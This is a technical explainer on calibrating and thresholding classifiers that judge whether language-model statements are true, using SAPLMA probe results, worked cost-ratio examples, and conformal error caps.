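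A threshold tuned for equal costs gives only one point on the calibration curve, and setting a threshold for a different cost ratio also requires the curve's slope in log-odds. If the curve passes through 50% at a raw score of 0.88, and a false acceptance is four times as costly as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.967 with a slope of 1, 0.992 with a slope of 0.5, and 0.997 with a slope of 0.36. SAPLMA's published thresholds are therefore not enough to determine the threshold for that cost ratio.

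### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration replaces each raw score with an estimate of $c(s)$ made from labelled statements. The three classic methods make different assumptions about the shape of $c(s)$.

Platt scaling fits a sigmoid. The version used here chooses the intercept $a$ and slope $b$ in $\text{logit}\,c = a + b\,\text{logit}\,s$ that make the observed labels most probable. The example above is a curve of this form. A few hundred labels can be enough, because the method estimates only two numbers and uses every label for both. The fitted curve may be wrong if the real one has a different shape, and this is hardest to notice at high scores, where there are often few false statements. Temperature scaling, a related method, fits only the slope. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct an upward shift like SAPLMA's.

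Histogram binning sorts the labelled statements into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of statements there that are true. It makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship between score and probability. Each bin needs its own data, so ten bins with a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points require roughly 1,000 labels. All statements in a bin get the same probability, so a developer can't place a threshold inside a bin.

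Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never decreases. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, merging neighbouring statements whenever a higher score would otherwise get a lower probability. For example, if five statements, from lowest to highest score, are false, true, false, true and true, their probabilities become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The data determine the number and width of the steps, so the method can follow curves that Platt scaling can't, but it usually needs more labels to do so reliably. The top step is especially risky when the threshold is strict. If the five highest-scoring statements happen to be true, the method gives them a probability of 1, although that result is compatible with a real share of true statements as low as about 55%.

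In the hate-speech experiments, isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other recalibration methods, including two newer ones, and was at least ten times faster. It may not be the best choice for someone with 200 labelled statements.

Recalibrating takes about as much information as moving the threshold, since both require an estimate of where the curve reaches $t^*$. For a single fixed cost ratio, moving the threshold is enough, and a developer can search for the best threshold directly without estimating the rest of the curve. Recalibration is more useful if the costs may change, if they differ between users, or if the system needs several thresholds. The earlier example of accepting, marking and deleting needs thresholds at probabilities of 0.95 and 0.25. On the example curve, these correspond to raw scores of 0.9996 and 0.45, both of which would be hard to guess from the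 costs alone.

Recalibration is also the better choice if the curve goes down anywhere, because a single threshold can't then reproduce the best decisions. In the extreme case, the scores rank answers in the wrong order. Three of Cherif's six methods gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, so a stricter threshold would have removed the wrong answers last. Histogram binning can correct this, as can Platt scaling with a negative slope. Isotonic regression doesn't allow the curve to fall, so it can correct this only if the scores are reversed first. Smaller dips may be noise. Cherif also found an uneven relationship between self-consistency scores and error rates in the middle of the range, but each group had only 75 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points.

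### Statements with the same score but different chances of being true

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to a large group of statements. Half of them are about a topic it handles well, and 99% of those are true. The other half are about a harder topic, and only 61% of those are true. Overall, 80% are true, so $c(0.9) = 0.8$ and recalibration correctly changes the score to 0.8. No threshold can separate the two halves, because their scores are still identical.

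Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance of the real probabilities among statements with the same score the grouping loss. In their framework, the expected squared error of a score, which is the Brier score, has three parts:

$$\text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

In the example, the calibration loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, which is the only part of the loss that recalibration removes. The two real probabilities are each 0.19 away from their average, so the grouping loss is $0.19^2 = 0.036$. The remaining 0.124 comes from uncertainty about individual statements, and would remain even if the classifier scored each statement with its topic's real probability.

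The cost of grouping loss depends on the threshold. At a cost ratio of 4, accepting and flagging these statements both cost 0.80 on average. Someone who could tell the two topics apart would accept statements on the first at a cost of 0.04 and flag those on the second at a cost of 0.61, which averages 0.325. Using the shared score therefore adds 0.475 to the average cost per statement. At a cost ratio of 1, it adds nothing, because 99% and 61% are both above the threshold of 0.5 and the system should accept all the statements either way.

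In general, the variance alone doesn't determine the loss, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive limits for it. When $c(s)$ is exactly at the threshold, the limits are simplest:

$$(c_A + c_R)\,GL \;\le\; \text{loss} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c_A + c_R)\,\sqrt{GL}$$

where $GL$ is the grouping loss at that score. With a cost ratio of 4, the example has limits of 0.18 and 0.475, so it is the worst case for its variance. Further from the threshold, the same variance usually does less harm, because fewer of the real probabilities fall on the other side of $t^*$. Grouping loss therefore matters most for borderline statements, while a badly distorted curve can cause larger losses further away.

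In Cherif's data, answers with the same score probably have very different chances of being correct, unless the scores fully reflect how much the questions differ in difficulty. The small language models gave wrong answers to 2.5% of the commonsense questions, 74% of the open-domain questions and 93% of the questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A single curve for all three mixes answers that are almost always right with answers that are almost always wrong.

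Reducing grouping loss requires information besides the score. The simplest approach is to fit a separate calibration curve for each topic or task. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose a more general version that divides the statements into regions according to the model's internal representation and calculates the share of true statements for each combination of region and score. Using only one region is the same as ordinary histogram binning, while using too many leaves too few labelled statements in each combination for a reliable estimate. More demanding options are to retrain the classifier's last layer or to train a second model that takes both the score and the original input.

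These options did better than recalibration alone in the hate-speech experiments. The estimated loss from grouping explained about half of the variation in how much they improved on isotonic regression, compared with at most a tenth for the AUC, the Brier score or the usual calibration errors. Recalibration was enough where this estimate was low, and a high estimate was a reason for further training. However, the estimate can miss some of the grouping loss because it detects only differences that the chosen regions reveal, and retraining the last layer often helped more than it predicted. The choice can also depend on computing time, because training boosted decision trees on the scores and inputs took about ten million times as much as isotonic regression.

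These experiments used hate speech, so their exact figures may not carry over to truthfulness classifiers. With enough labelled sentences, a developer can make the same diagnosis for SAPLMA. If true and false sentences with the same score differ in topic or wording, the developer can use that difference to separate them. If they don't differ in any information available to the classifier, the best option is to apply the cost rule to their shared probability.

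## Tuning the threshold on a held-out validation split

With enough labelled statements, a developer can choose a threshold without first recalibrating the scores. The developer calculates the total cost of the errors each possible threshold would produce on those statements, then picks the threshold with the lowest total cost. Sheng and Ling describe this procedure in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (2006). The scores need to rank statements well, but they don't have to be calibrated probabilities.

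### The search

1. Score every statement in the validation split and sort the scores.
2. Take the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring scores as a candidate threshold. Add one candidate above the highest score, which flags everything, and one below the lowest, which accepts everything.
3. For each candidate, multiply the number of false acceptances by the cost ratio and add the number of false flags.
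4. Keep the candidate with the lowest total and freeze it.
5. Test it on labelled statements that played no part in the earlier steps.

No other thresholds need checking, because the cost changes only when the threshold moves past a statement's score. Sheng and Ling use the observed scores as candidates. Midpoints between adjacent scores give the same decisions on the split but leave a margin, so the system won't flag a new statement just because it scores slightly below a known true one.

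Gourabathina and colleagues instead try 99 fixed thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.99, on a held-out development set. This grid can miss the best threshold if the classifier is very overconfident. In the calibration example above, a cost ratio of 4 required a raw threshold of 0.992, which is above the grid's highest value. The grid must also use the same scale as the scores. Gourabathina and colleagues define one of their confidence scores as an average of log-probabilities, which can't be above zero. Unless they converted it first, every threshold on the grid would reject every answer.

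Suppose a validation split contains six true statements, scored 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.72, and six false ones, scored 0.93, 0.84, 0.79, 0.66, 0.41 and 0.20.

| Threshold | False acceptances | False flags | Cost at ratio 1 | Cost at ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.99 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.94 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| 0.92 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
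| 0.895 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.86 | 1 | 1 | **2** | 5 |
| 0.815 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.755 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.69 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.535 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.305 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| below 0.20 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 24 |

With equal costs, the search selects a threshold of 0.86, which gives two errors. The default of 0.5 gives four, as does 0.535, because no statement scores between them. With a cost ratio of 4, the search selects 0.94, which gives a cost of 3. Treating the scores as probabilities would give a threshold of 4/5 = 0.8 and a cost of 9, because that threshold accepts the false statements that score 0.84 and 0.93.

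The chosen threshold moves in jumps as the cost ratio $r$ increases. The cost is $r + 1$ at a threshold of 0.86 and 3 at 0.94, so the choice switches from 0.86 to 0.94 when $r$ passes 2. It then stays at 0.94, whether $r$ is 4 or 400, because no false statement in the split scores above 0.93. A very cautious developer can only find out how much higher to set the threshold by using a split that contains false statements with very high scores.

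At a ratio of exactly 2, the thresholds 0.86 and 0.94 tie. Sheng and Ling break ties by choosing the minimum in the wider "valley" of the cost curve, where a small error in the threshold does less harm. Their rule selects 0.86 here, because its valley runs from about 0.76 to 0.92, while the valley around 0.94 runs from 0.92 to at most 1.

With so few statements, a single label can change which threshold is chosen. If the annotators had labelled the statement at 0.93 true, the classifier would accept no falsehoods at a threshold of 0.86 and flag only one true statement, while at 0.94 it would flag four true statements. The chosen threshold for a cost ratio of 4 would then drop from 0.94 to 0.86. Disputable labels therefore matter most for high-scoring statements, and a developer should have those labels checked twice.

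Sheng and Ling tested the search on 12 standard datasets, including medical records and credit applications, using decision trees and cost ratios from 2 to 20. It gave lower costs than the theoretical threshold $r/(r+1)$ on nine datasets and identical costs on one. It also did better than weighting the training examples by cost on seven datasets, tied on two and did worse on three, which fits Elkan's advice to put the costs into the threshold. However, they applied the theoretical threshold to uncorrected probabilities, so recalibration might have removed much of the search's advantage over it. None of the datasets involved judging whether a sentence is true.

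### SAPLMA's tuned thresholds

Azaria and Mitchell tuned SAPLMA's threshold on 30% (about 73) of the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written and tested it on the rest (about 172). They trained 14 probes for each layer on the six-topic dataset and averaged the results. Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 probes per layer.

| Layer | Original: accuracy at 0.5 | Original: tuned accuracy | Original: average threshold | Replication: accuracy at 0.5 | Replication: tuned accuracy | Replication: average threshold |
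|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last (32nd) | 61.9% | 70.5% | 0.869 | 64.1% | 72.6% | 0.891 |
| 28th | 63.6% | 71.3% | 0.884 | 64.1% | 72.0% | 0.828 |
| 24th | 61.3% | 69.9% | 0.880 | 62.1% | 69.7% | 0.850 |
| 20th | 60.3% | 65.9% | 0.906 | 59.7% | 66.7% | 0.887 |
| Middle (16th) | 55.7% | 65.0% | 0.812 | 55.8% | 64.7% | 0.795 |

Tuning the threshold raised accuracy at every layer in both studies, by 5.6 to 9.3 percentage points. At the 28th layer, the gain was 7.7 points in the original study and 7.9 in the replication.

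The original study measured accuracy at the 0.5 threshold on all 245 sentences, but measured accuracy at the tuned threshold on only the 70% left for testing. Part of the gain could therefore come from easier sentences in the test portion. Accuracy at 0.5 was 63.6% on the full set, and on a random 172 of the 245 sentences it would typically differ from that by about 2 points. This is too little to explain the whole gain, but a fair comparison would apply both thresholds to the same test sentences.

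Another developer can't copy the average thresholds. Each probe needs its own threshold because it starts training from different random weights and can end up with a somewhat different scale of scores. Azaria and Mitchell don't report how much the 14 thresholds varied. The two studies used the same sentences and probe design, so the gap between 0.884 and 0.828 for the 28th layer suggests that the thresholds varied considerably.

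### What a threshold of 0.88 measures

Azaria and Mitchell don't name the criterion they used to tune the thresholds, but it was probably accuracy, the only performance measure they report at those thresholds. A threshold tuned for accuracy marks the raw score at which a sentence is as likely to be true as false. The gap between 0.5 and 0.88 therefore measures how much too high SAPLMA's scores were for these sentences and doesn't reflect any preference for caution.

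If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.8838 would imply a cost ratio of about 7.6. The same calculation gives 4.3 for the middle layer, 9.7 for the 20th, and 4.8 for the 28th layer in the replication. These figures can't be cost ratios, because the relative cost of the two errors doesn't depend on which layer a probe reads or how often someone trains it.

A developer who minds false acceptances more should therefore add that preference to the correction by running the search with a cost ratio above 1. In the twelve-statement example, the correction alone raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.86, and a cost ratio of 4 raises it further to 0.94. Azaria and Mitchell recognise part of this in their limitations section, where they say that a developer who wants to accept only statements the language model is sure of could raise the threshold above 0.5, but that finding the exact value would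 require some form of calibration.

Other criteria contain cost ratios that are harder to see. The F1 score is common in papers on detection. If "true" is the class to detect, it equals

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true statements accepted}}{\text{all statements accepted} + \text{all true statements}}$$

When "true" is the positive class, accepting one more statement with probability $p$ of being true adds $2p$ on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is greater than $F_1/2$. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold on calibrated probabilities is never above 0.5, and tuning for F1 treats a false flag as at least as bad as a false acceptance. If "false" is the positive class, the bias is reversed. With a best F1 of 0.6, the system would flag any statement with more than a 30% chance of being false, which treats a false acceptance as about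 2.3 times as bad as a false flag. Developers therefore can't tell which error a threshold tuned for F1 favors without knowing the positive class.

The mix of statements in the split also affects the threshold. Simhi and colleagues set their threshold between certain and uncertain answers by weighting confident errors and uncertain correct answers equally. Wrong answers were rare in their data, and when they kept the natural proportions, their first results gave lower thresholds, which let more confident errors through. They then sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made the threshold stricter.

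Balancing suited their purpose because they wanted a conservative count of confident errors. But a balanced sample, like balanced accuracy, has a cost ratio built in. If 90% of answers are right, balancing gives each wrong answer 9 times the weight of a right one, so applying a cost ratio of 9 to the balanced split makes the effective ratio 81.

### How much the sample size matters

An accuracy of 71.3% on 172 test sentences has a standard error of

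$$\sqrt{\frac{0.713 \times 0.287}{172}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. The probe's accuracy on a very large number of such sentences could reasonably be anywhere from 65% to 78%. If Azaria and Mitchell drew a new split for each of the 14 probes, the average covers more of the 245 sentences, and the standard error is nearer 3 points. Halving an error of 3.5 points takes four times as many test sentences, or about 690.

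Training more probes doesn't reduce this error, because averaging over 14 or 20 trainings removes only the variation from random starting weights, and the sentences stay the same. The replication also used the original 245 sentences, so its close agreement confirms that the procedure gives these results on them, but a new set could give different results. The same caution applies to Azaria and Mitchell's finding that the 28th layer was significantly better than the others. Its 0.8-point lead over the last layer is between one and two sentences out of 172, and in the replication the last layer was ahead after tuning.

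The gain from tuning is also uncertain. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.88 affects only sentences with scores in between. Suppose the test portion had 41 such sentences, 27 false and 14 true. Raising the threshold would correct 27 errors and cause 14, a net gain of 13 sentences, which is about the gain that Azaria and Mitchell report. The standard error of that net gain is about $\sqrt{41}$, or 6.4 sentences, so the gain is only about two standard errors. The upward shift in the scores is probably real, because SAPLMA accepted about 70% of sentences when fewer than half were true, but the size of the accuracy gain from tuning is much less certain.

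When costs are unequal, a few high-cost errors can make up most of the measured cost. Suppose a false acceptance costs 9, a wrong flag costs 1, and the system wrongly accepts 5% of all statements and wrongly flags 30%. The average cost is 0.75 per statement, with a standard error of 0.15, a fifth of its value, when measured on 172 statements. More than half of that cost comes from about nine false acceptances.

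The threshold itself is even harder to estimate than the accuracy. Let $\delta$ be the distance between a candidate and the best threshold. The extra cost of using the candidate grows roughly with $\delta^2$, because for statements near the best threshold, accepting and flagging cost nearly the same. The random error in comparing the two thresholds comes only from the statements between them, and with $n$ labels it is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta/n}$. The search can't reliably tell the thresholds apart until $\delta^2$ is larger than that error, which means that

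$$\delta \gtrsim n^{-1/3}$$

apart from a constant. It therefore takes eight times as many labels to halve the typical error in the threshold. Fortunately, halving $\delta$ cuts the extra cost to a quarter. The two studies of SAPLMA fit this pattern, since their average thresholds for the 28th layer were 0.056 apart but their tuned accuracies differed by less than one point.

### Why the test statements must be untouched

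The chosen threshold has the lowest cost of the many tried, partly by luck. To see how large this effect can be, suppose a classifier with no skill ranks 72 statements, half of them true, in random order. If it flags everything, it gets 36 right. As the threshold comes down, each true statement it accepts adds one correct decision and each false one removes one, until it accepts everything and is back at 36. On average, this random walk peaks about 4.8 above 36, so the classifier appears to be 57% accurate at its best threshold.

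That is a gain of almost 7 points from chance alone, nearly as much as tuning gained for SAPLMA. With 244 statements, the useless classifier would still reach about 54%. A classifier that ranks statements well benefits less from luck, because fewer thresholds come close to the lowest cost. But the real improvement can only be measured on statements that the search didn't use, which is how Azaria and Mitchell measured it.

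Choosing any setting by comparing test results, not just the threshold, tends to inflate the reported performance. Azaria and Mitchell tested five layers on the generated sentences, and the usually quoted figure of 71.3% comes from the layer that did best. The highest of five noisy results tends to be too high. A stricter procedure would choose the layer and threshold together on the validation split, then test only that combination. If the developer adjusts the threshold after seeing the test result, the test sentences have become part of the tuning, and the final figure should come from new sentences.

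A split can also leak if near-copies of a statement fall on both sides of it. Servedio and colleagues built a dataset from several answers to each trivia question, so it contains both "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Guinevere was married to Arthur". If one version is in the validation set and the other is in the test set, the test result overstates how well the threshold works on new facts. All answers to a question should go in the same set.

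### Getting more from few labels

Reserving 30% of a small dataset for tuning leaves a small sample for both tuning and testing. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels. For SAPLMA, a developer could divide the 245 sentences into five groups of 49, tune the threshold on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested once. Each threshold would then be tuned on 196 sentences instead of 73, and the combined test would cover all 245. The developer would then tune the final threshold on all 245 sentences. The cross-validated accuracy describes this tuning procedure, not the final threshold specifically.

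This works because none of the 245 sentences were in the probe's training data. Tuning on the training statements, even if no other labelled statements are available, gives a poor threshold because a classifier separates the examples it was trained on better than new ones. With the 20th layer of OPT-6.7b, SAPLMA classified 86.4% of its training statements correctly but only 71.0% of statements on a topic it hadn't seen. A threshold tuned on the training scores would be based on far fewer high-scoring falsehoods than the probe will produce in use.

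Sheng and Ling solve this with a second layer of cross-validation. They divide the training data into ten parts, train on nine, score the tenth, and repeat until every training example has a score from a classifier that hadn't seen it. They then use these scores to search for the threshold. To test the procedure, they run it inside an outer ten-fold cross-validation, so the test data never influence the threshold. One run trains a classifier at least 100 times. Sheng and Ling call the search time-consuming but worthwhile, and a probe as small as SAPLMA trains quickly.

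### What "held out" means for SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell kept the 73 tuning sentences separate from both the probe's training data and the test sentences. But the tuning and test sentences came from the same set, written by one language model using one method and labelled by the same three people. The probe, trained only on template statements, reached 63.6% accuracy on the model-written sentences at a threshold of 0.5, and 71.3% after they tuned the threshold on the 73 labelled sentences. Only the 63.6% therefore measures how well the probe works on a new kind of text without labelled examples of it.

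The researchers did not train the probe on any generated sentences, because it could then learn which types of generated sentence are usually true, and they wanted to know whether the language model represents truth in general. They expected that training on generated sentences would give much higher accuracy and might be useful in practice. Tuning the threshold uses the same kind of information, but only to set one number, so it can't teach the probe anything about particular types of sentence or change the order of the scores.

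A developer can tune the threshold on examples of the target text, and a validation split is most useful when it resembles the text the system will judge. However, the developer must collect and label those examples, and the result applies to that kind of text. A random split of one dataset can't show whether the threshold also works elsewhere.

### When tuning doesn't help

Servedio and colleagues also tried tuning on answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of questions from 14 quiz websites. They had each language model answer every question ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the answers by comparing them with reference answers. They then trained probes on the answers to questions from 13 of the websites and tested them on the fourteenth. The table shows the average accuracy for Llama 2-7b.

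| Layer | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Last (32nd) | 56.2% | 55.2% |
| 28th | 56.4% | 55.0% |
| 24th | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| 20th | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| 16th | 59.4% | 58.7% |

Tuning lowered the average at every layer, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. For OPT-6.7b, the averages for the last, 28th, 24th and 20th layers fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points. Servedio and colleagues headed this result "Threshold Optimization Fails" on their conference poster.

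The search worked as designed but had little to correct. These probes were trained on the same kind of text they classified, with equal numbers of true and false answers, so their scores were probably not shifted upward overall. They also ranked the answers poorly. If the scores of true and false answers form two bell curves of equal width and 0.5 was already the best threshold, accuracies of 56% to 59% correspond to an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.63. In comparison, SAPLMA's AUC on the sentences written by OPT-6.7b was 0.76.

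Three of Llama's answers about Roquefort cheese illustrate the problem. The probe gave a score of 0.794 to the true statement that Roquefort is made from sheep's milk, 0.488 to a reworded version of it, and 0.851 to the false statement that Roquefort is made from cow's milk. A threshold of 0.5 classifies only one of the three correctly, and a threshold of 0.82 misclassifies all of them. Accepting all three classifies the most correctly, but it lets the false one through.

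Different questions can need different thresholds, even when the probe ranks the answers to each question correctly. For a question about the first poet buried in Poets' Corner, any threshold between 0.373 and 0.456 separates the true answers shown in the paper from the false one. For a question about South Korea's first Grand Prix, the threshold has to be between 0.291 and 0.305, so no single threshold works for both questions.

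When the cost curve is nearly flat, the position of its lowest point depends on chance, and the chosen threshold can easily be worse than 0.5. The results for individual websites fit this explanation. On one website with 118 answers from OPT-6.7b, accuracy fell by between 6 and 9 points at all five layers after tuning. On the largest website, with 1,085 answers, accuracy never changed by more than 2 points. Some of these changes may have occurred because the answers used for testing differed before and after tuning.

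Servedio and colleagues also tested probes trained on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, a setup closer to the experiment where tuning had worked. They again found no solid improvement. A high tuned threshold therefore does not always fix template-trained probes on model-written text. Before tuning, a developer can compare the share of validation statements accepted at 0.5 with the share that is true. If the two are far apart, the scores have probably shifted, and tuning may help. The developer can also check the AUC on the validation split, because no threshold will make the classifier useful if the AUC is close to 0.5.

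### Setting the threshold without labels

A developer with no labelled statements can choose what share of statements to accept and set the threshold to match. Azaria and Mitchell did this for a method they compared with SAPLMA, in which OPT-6.7b was given a few labelled examples and then classified a new statement itself. The model tended to assign a higher probability to "true" regardless of the statement, so they divided the probability of "true" by the probability of "false" and accepted statements with an above-average ratio. For the generated sentences, they say that their evaluation ensured equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts, in line with the roughly equal numbers of true and false sentences. A threshold at the average ensures this only if it splits the ratios in half, as the median always does.

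The method removed the model's bias towards "true" but couldn't improve its ranking. The AUC was about 0.48, and accuracy was 50% to 51%.

This approach can work well for a classifier that ranks statements better. If the share accepted equals the base rate, the number of false acceptances must equal the number of false flags, because every false statement accepted takes the place of a true one. Half of the statements in the twelve-statement example are true, and accepting the top six gives a threshold of about 0.86, the same as the search with labels and equal costs. On the sentences written by OPT-6.7b, accepting the half that SAPLMA scored highest would have given an accuracy of about 69% if the scores followed the two bell curves described above. That is close to the 71.3% Azaria and Mitchell achieved with 73 labels.

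The developer still has to know the base rate. If 90% of statements are true and the system accepts only half, it wrongly flags at least 40% of all statements, however good the classifier is. Estimating the base rate also requires labels, but 100 are enough to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points. The developer can then use thousands of unlabelled scores to find precisely which threshold accepts that share of statements.

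A fixed share is less helpful when the costs are unequal. At a cost ratio of 4, the best choice in the example is to accept only the three highest-scoring statements, a quarter of the total. You couldn't work that out from the base rate of one half, or from the scores without their labels. Fixing the share makes more sense when there is a practical limit, such as when a team can check only 50 statements a day. To find as many false statements as possible, the team would check the 50 with the lowest scores.

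Azaria and Mitchell suggest another option that needs no labels, which is to train several classifiers and accept a statement only if all or nearly all classify it as true. This reduces errors from the random starting weights of a single probe. It does much less to reduce errors that the probes share, and 14 probes trained on the same template statements are likely to share the tendency to score plausible sentences too high. The number of votes required is also a threshold, and choosing it well again requires labelled statements.

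## Capping the share of false statements that get through

Some developers can't name a cost ratio but can say how many errors they would tolerate, perhaps because a contract or regulation sets a limit. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) contrasts minimising the total cost of errors with limiting the probability of the more serious error. Statisticians call the second approach Neyman–Pearson classification. The developer caps false acceptances, then accepts as many true statements as the cap allows. With a given classifier, this usually means choosing the lowest threshold that keeps false acceptances within the cap.

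### Three shares that a cap can limit

A "5% cap" can refer to the share of false statements that the system accepts or to the share of accepted statements that are false. If the system accepts a share $x$ of false statements and $y$ of true ones, and the base rate is $\pi$, the second share is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,x}{(1-\pi)\,x + \pi y}$$

Some researchers cap a third quantity, $(1-\pi)x$, which is the share of all statements that are both false and accepted. The table shows all three quantities for a classifier that accepts 10% of false statements and 60% of true ones.

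| Base rate | False statements accepted | Accepted statements that are false | All statements that are false and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 9% |

The share of false statements that the system accepts doesn't depend on the base rate, so a developer can estimate it from false statements alone. But readers see only accepted statements, so they need to know what share of those are false to judge how far to trust them. A developer who promises readers "at most 10% errors" based on the first share could be wrong by a factor of six.

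### Why the observed rate isn't enough

The share of false statements that get through can exceed a 5% cap even if the threshold is the lowest one that lets through no more than 5% of the false validation statements. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, with scores drawn from two bell curves. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the actual error rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

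The method lets through as many false validation statements as the cap allows, so the actual rate is about as likely to be above the cap as below it. A reliable method has to leave a margin, whose size depends on how many false statements the developer has labelled.

### Split conformal thresholds

Split conformal prediction, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the late 1990s, provides a simple margin. To cap the share of false statements accepted at $\alpha$:

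1. Score the $n$ false statements in the validation split.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate $k = (1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up to a whole number.
4. Put the threshold just above the $k$-th score. If $k$ is greater than $n$, flag everything.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the validation statements and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. Random sampling from a single source ensures this, but a move to a new topic can break it. Under this assumption, a new false statement is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The system accepts it only if it lands above the $k$-th score, so (ignoring ties) the probability of acceptance is

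$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The twelve-statement split used earlier to search for the lowest cost has six false statements, scored 0.20, 0.41, 0.66, 0.79, 0.84 and 0.93. For a 30% cap, $k$ is 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, rounded up to 5, so the threshold goes just above the fifth score, 0.84, and the system accepts five of the six true statements. For a 20% cap, $k$ is 6, so the threshold goes just above the sixth score, 0.93, and the system accepts only three true statements. For a 10% cap, $k$ is 7, but there is no seventh score, so the system flags everything.

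The guarantee holds on average over repeated draws of both the validation split and the new statement, so the threshold from any one split may let through a larger share of false statements than the cap allows. With 19 false statements and a 5% cap, for example, the threshold goes just above the highest score among them. The average rate of false acceptance is then exactly 5%, but the actual rate is above 5% for 38% of such splits and above 10% for 14% of them. A developer usually has one split and keeps its threshold for a long time, so a guarantee about the average may not be enough.

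### The minimum of 59 false statements

Tong and colleagues instead choose the threshold so that the actual rate stays below the cap with a stated confidence. The strictest threshold the validation data can supply is just above the highest of the $n$ false scores. It breaks a 5% cap only if none of the $n$ statements came from the highest-scoring 5% of all false statements. Each statement falls outside that group with probability 0.95, so all $n$ do with probability $0.95^n$. For 95% confidence,

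$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

The developer therefore needs at least 59 false statements. The same formula gives 29 for a 10% cap at 95% confidence, 45 for a 5% cap at 90% confidence, and 299 for a 1% cap at 95% confidence. (Tong and colleagues print the 29 and the 45 the wrong way round.) If 95% of statements are true, the developer needs to label about 1,180 statements to find 59 false ones.

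With more false statements, the threshold can drop below the highest score. If the threshold is just above the $k$-th score, the chance that the actual rate exceeds the cap is at most

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{n-j}$$

and the method picks the smallest $k$ that keeps this below the chosen risk. The table shows how many false validation statements may score above the threshold under a 5% cap.

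| False statements in the split | Observed rate only | Split conformal | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | 0 | impossible |
| 59 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 126 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 500 | 25 | 24 | 16 |

The first row is roughly the number of false sentences among the 73 that Azaria and Mitchell used to tune SAPLMA, and the third is the total number of false sentences they had. To set a 5% cap with 95% confidence, they would have needed to use more of their labeled sentences to choose the threshold.

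Tong and colleagues call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces scores, calibrated or not. *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends it to several classes ordered by severity. A developer with enough labelled examples of both dangerous and harmless falsehoods could use this extension to set a stricter cap on the dangerous ones.

A wrong label on a high-scoring statement can shift the threshold, as it can in the cost-based search. SAPLMA's test set contains at least one possible example, the disputed sentence about sunshine in Lima. According to *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021), wrong labels make the umbrella algorithm too cautious, and correcting for them allows a lower threshold.

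### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalise the split conformal method from yes-or-no errors to losses of different sizes. Let $\ell_i(t)$ be the loss from validation statement $i$ at threshold $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The method picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{\ell_1(t) + \dots + \ell_n(t) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

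The extra 1 stands for the new statement, whose unknown loss is set to the worst possible value. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on the new statement is then at most $\alpha$, again averaged over draws of the validation split. If the split contains only false statements and each acceptance has a loss of 1, the rule is the same as the split conformal one. A developer could also give a wrong drug dose a loss of 1 and a wrong film date a loss of 0.1 to cap the average harm.

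In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images to enforce a 10% cap on the average share of each gut polyp that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the measured share averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The cap held on average, but some splits must have exceeded it.

The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. False acceptances meet this condition, but the share of accepted statements that are false does not. In the twelve-statement split, a threshold of 0.86 accepts six statements, one of them false (17%). Raising it to 0.92 removes two true statements and keeps the false one, so the share rises to 25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, their method may miss its target by almost any amount.

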